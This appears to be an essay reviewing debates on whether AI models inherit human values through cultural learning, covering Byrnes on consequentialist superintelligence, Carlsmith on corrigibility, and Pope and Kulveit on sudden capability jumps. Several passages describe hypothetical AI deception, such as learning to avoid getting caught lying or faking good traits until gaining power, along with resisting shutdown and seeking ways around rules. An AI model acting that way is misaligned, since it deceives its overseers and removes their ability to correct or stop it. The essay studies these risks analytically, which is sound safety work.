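Some of what twin studies attribute to genes may also be culture. Parents pass on habits along with genes, so a method that ignores the habits can overestimate the effect of the genes. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) reports that estimates of the heritability of IQ fall from between 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.29 and 0.42 when researchers include cultural transmission from parents. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) makes the same general point about human traits. However, IQ is a poor proxy for decency, and the correction may not be as large for traits such as honesty.

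The small effect of the home in twin studies matters less than it seems to for predicting what a model inherits. Pretraining mostly resembles learning from other adults in a society, and twin studies cannot detect those adults' influence if it reaches all households equally.

### Cultures also transmit cruelty

The same processes that spread generosity can spread harm, because someone who is good at learning norms will learn harmful ones too. Uchiyama and colleagues mention female genital mutilation as a maladaptive cultural practice. Families often continue it because their neighbours expect them to, and a girl's relatives may sincerely think they are doing right by her.

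Most people who write about slavery today condemn it, and AI assistants follow them. But cultural inheritance doesn't help with wrongs that most writers accept. A model trained on the text of 1750 would have learned that many respectable people saw nothing wrong with slavery, and later generations may find similar errors in today's text.

A weaker version of the optimistic argument can withstand this objection. A model that shares the common moral errors of its time would still be much closer to human values than one with drives that no person has ever had.

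### Culture without social instincts

Byrnes raises a more basic objection about what a learner needs to benefit from a culture. He traces people's wish to follow norms to inborn social instincts, as in his example of the ice-cream queue. On this view, a child takes her culture's rules to heart partly because she already cares what others think and feel, whereas a model learns the rules without having such instincts.

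Psychopathy gives the objection some force, because exposure to a decent culture is evidently not enough to make every person decent. Psychopaths grow up in the same cultures as everybody else and usually know the rules, but feel little guilt about breaking them.

A language model need not behave like a psychopath. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes writes that AI systems that learn by imitation are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are not ruthless. The ruthless AI in his title is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He accepts that imitation gives today's models their good behaviour, but expects imitation to stop doing so once AI goes far beyond what people have written.

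He starts by observing that impressive achievements, such as building a company or founding a science, don't happen by chance. He can think of only two ways an AI might manage them. It could imitate skilled people, or it could want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about. He calls the second way *consequentialism* and thinks it turns harmless aims into dangerous ones. For example, a system that starts with "it's bad to lie" may end up with "it's bad to get caught lying", because that version interferes least with its other aims.

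Byrnes explains why imitation must run out by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, people invented writing, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes doubts that current language models could do anything similar. If they could, he argues, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and the only test that could work over so long a time is success in achieving goals. As the new ideas piled up, the influence of pretraining would fade.

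Humanity went through the same process without becoming uniformly ruthless. Byrnes would reply that people are consequentialists who also have social instincts. Each generation inherits those instincts genetically, however much the culture has changed. A model has no equivalent of genes, because further training can alter any of its parameters.

A reader of Byrnes's post asked why a model couldn't pick up human-like goals, including social instincts, by imitating people who have them. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He said a model can imitate Joe before the month and Joe after it, but it can't imitate how Joe's understanding grew, at least not well enough to master a subject that nobody has invented yet. This answer depends on an empirical claim about the limits of language models, which later models could refute.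 Even if they did, the reader's question would remain open, since a model could learn to make discoveries as people do without learning to care as people do.

### Whether the inheritance lasts

The experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI gave mixed evidence on whether documents about good character still affect a model after reinforcement learning. Both companies tested added text about AI, so their results provide little evidence on whether a model keeps the ordinary decency it learned from millions of other documents.

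*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the inheritance would fail even if post-training selects a good character from those the model learned in pretraining. Its example is a robot that runs on Claude and has to make coffee while a baby sits between it and the coffee machine. A kind character makes the model less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and more likely to reject the idea if it comes up. Reinforcement learning then changes both the ideas the model produces and the way it chooses among them, in whatever direction earns more reward.

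The main worry in the post is that the training text contains no real superintelligence for the model to copy. A model that became superintelligent would have to work out how its character would behave with abilities that no character in the text has had. People who grew wiser and more capable would change their values too, but through a human process of experience and reflection. Years of rewards for solving programming problems would change a model differently, and there is no reason to expect the two processes to lead to the same values.

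Readers pointed out that people have no kind superintelligence to imitate either. Anyone who became far more intelligent through drugs or brain implants would face much the same problem, so the post compares a specific risk for AI with an idealised future for people. Another reader expected the traits developers reinforce to mostly persist as a model improved. On this view, the danger is that the model only appeared to have good traits, and its real traits would show once it had power. The same reader thought developers could aim to build AI safety researchers of about human ability, which would not need values fit for a superintelligence.

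Both sides rely on argument, but an experiment could measure how quickly ordinary norms weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning. This would at least show whether the weakening slows or continues.

### How close is close enough

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, discussed the last step of the optimistic argument. He disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence with strange drives would create a world worthless to people.

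Carlsmith finds strange drives plausible, but gives a reason to doubt them. Pretraining gives a model human concepts, such as goodness, which could then become motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them want it as such. This is the clearest advantage of the cultural analogy over the genetic one, though having a concept doesn't ensure that training will turn it into a motive. As evidence for strange drives, Carlsmith showed an excerpt from a model's private reasoning about whether to give a false answer. It kept returning to phrases such as "they parted illusions", and he said it gave the impression of an alien mind that might betray you.

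Carlsmith also doubts that being human-like is always an advantage. People resist being shut down or having their minds changed by force, but developers want AI systems to accept both. A model that inherited our attitudes might react to its situation as a person would, and Carlsmith thinks a person would find that situation very disturbing. Few of us would trust a human with unlimited power, so being human-like would not be enough reason to trust a model with it.

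Carlsmith's most important point is that an AI may not need human values to be safe. The older argument is that value is *fragile*, so an AI that understood nearly everything people care about except boredom might fill the universe with something repetitive and worthless. That matters if we plan to give an AI unlimited power. Carlsmith wants developers to build a more modest AI that is useful and lets people correct it and shut it down, which researchers call *corrigible*. He suggests that such an AI could refuse to take part in wrongdoing, like a conscientious objector, without resisting its developers.

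He knows of no comparable argument that corrigibility is fragile. A person whose idea of honesty differs a little from ours is usually still safe to live with. Image classifiers can mistake a gorilla for a school bus when somebody has altered the picture to fool them, but they handle most new pictures well. An AI's odd motives would cause disaster only if they led it to seek power in the situations that matter.

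A member of the audience pointed out that two people can agree about everything in ordinary life and still disagree once each searches hard for the best possible future. The further they search, the stranger their options become, and the more a small difference in values matters. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason for concern. He hopes an AI could treat rules against deception and resisting shutdown as limits on its actions, without trying to maximise anything. He acknowledged, though, that an AI with long-term goals might look for ways around such rules.

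If Carlsmith is right, it helps for a model to start closer to human values, even if the match is imperfect. Developers can test a model whose motives they broadly understand and use its help to build safer successors. A better starting point is much less reassuring if an AI will soon have unlimited power.

### Why human abilities grew so quickly

A separate argument for optimism concerns abilities. Some researchers expect a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept its behaviour safe stop working. They often point out that human brains changed little while people went from foraging to industry, and suggest that AI may also improve abruptly.

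Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward. People got round this bottleneck when they began to pass on what they had learned through culture. Pope illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. Suppose that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

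2 × 20 years × 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn permanently enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is conservative, since brains probably learn more efficiently, but nobody has measured the efficiency of either process. The conclusion would fail if a brain update carried less than about a hundred-thousandth as much lasting information as a generation of selection.

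AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models and deleting each one, keeping only a slight change to the recipe. They start each new model from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses many times more computing power than the last. If each run used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together would come to about 11 per cent of the newest. Recovering everything that went into them would then be a small gain compared with the enormous one people got from culture. Pope grants that AI could still improve rapidly in other ways, such as by doing AI research, but he expects the process to be less abrupt and easier to study as it happens.

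In a reply to Pope, Jan Kulveit doubts that the bottleneck ever existed in that form. Animals already had several ways to pass on what they learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain are *mirror neurons*, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit argues that if passing on more had been so valuable, evolution already had the means to do it.

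One reader objected that these channels are much weaker than speech. A monkey that imitates its mother learns how to do something but not why, and later generations don't improve on it. The chimpanzees that dropped the useless step in Horner and Whiten's experiment fit this objection, since they would probably lose a practice like soaking cassava. But Kulveit warns against such comparisons because thousands of generations of living with culture have changed human genes. He notes that chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but a hidden surplus of loyalty isn't why their ancestors became dogs.

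In Kulveit's account, the decisive event came when people who held an idea began to pass it on to more than one new person each, on average. Culture then became a second evolutionary search, which ran across many brains, worked faster than genetic evolution and continued after individuals died. It led to the use of fire, trade and symbolic communication.

His thought experiment separates the difficulty of the search from the width of the channel. In it, anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 per cent. The string holds about as much information as 16 characters of ordinary computer text, so even a poor learner could pass it on. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and a wider channel doesn't help until somebody finds the right one. Once parents start teaching it to their children, the odds that a person knows the string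 grow by half in each generation. If one person in 10,000 knew it at first, half the population would know it after 23 generations, which is under 500 years. Abilities would therefore stay level for a very long time and then jump.

Kulveit argues only that we know too little about the origins of culture to rule out something like this, so we can't dismiss the human precedent the way Pope does. His view of culture as a search is open to dispute. The experiments discussed in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* produced many of the orderly patterns we see in culture without any selection between variants, through the changes people made as they copied. If most of culture works like that, it may be a less powerful search than Kulveit supposes.

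He also points to an inefficiency in AI that looks rather like Pope's bottleneck. If you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new conversation, it has forgotten what you said. Pope's argument covers training, where no comparable loss occurs. But a model in use can solve a problem for one person and lose the solution when the conversation ends, just as what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way for models to keep such solutions and pass them on, AI might get some of the benefit that people got from culture.

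Pope and Kulveit also disagree about what human history implies for values. Pope doesn't think our use of contraception shows how an AI's aims could go wrong after training. People today learn throughout their lives in a modern environment, so he regards them as the product of a new training run, not as ancestral humans moved to an unfamiliar place. Kulveit notes that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly in line with genetic fitness, and that humans became the exception. He describes culture as a search misaligned with genetic fitness. That is an awkward precedent for optimists, because the process that gave people many of their norms also led them away from the fitness that had shaped them. Populations of AI agents that share ideas could drift from their developers' aims in a similar way.

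Pope has more to prove, because he concludes that human evolution is no evidence of how suddenly AI will improve. He would need evidence that our ancestors could already learn much more than they could pass on, that their abilities grew as they passed on more, and that AI has no similar reserve of unused learning. For the last point, he cites meta-learning, in which an outer training process builds a system that then learns quickly by itself. The original method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learning as on the outer. Later researchers removed nearly all the inner learning and got about the same performance. But those systems were small and did not pass what they learned to one another.

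Kulveit can block Pope's conclusion just by showing that the cause of the human leap is still unknown. To give a positive reason to expect a leap in AI, he would have to show that a discovery can cause one without any change in how much the learners can pass on. Researchers could look for this in groups of AI agents that leave notes for their successors, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiments on cooperation. They could give every group the same difficult tasks, fixing the length of the notes in some groups and increasing it in others. A sudden, lasting improvement in groups with notes of fixed length would support Kulveit, while steady gains that depended on longer notes would support Pope.
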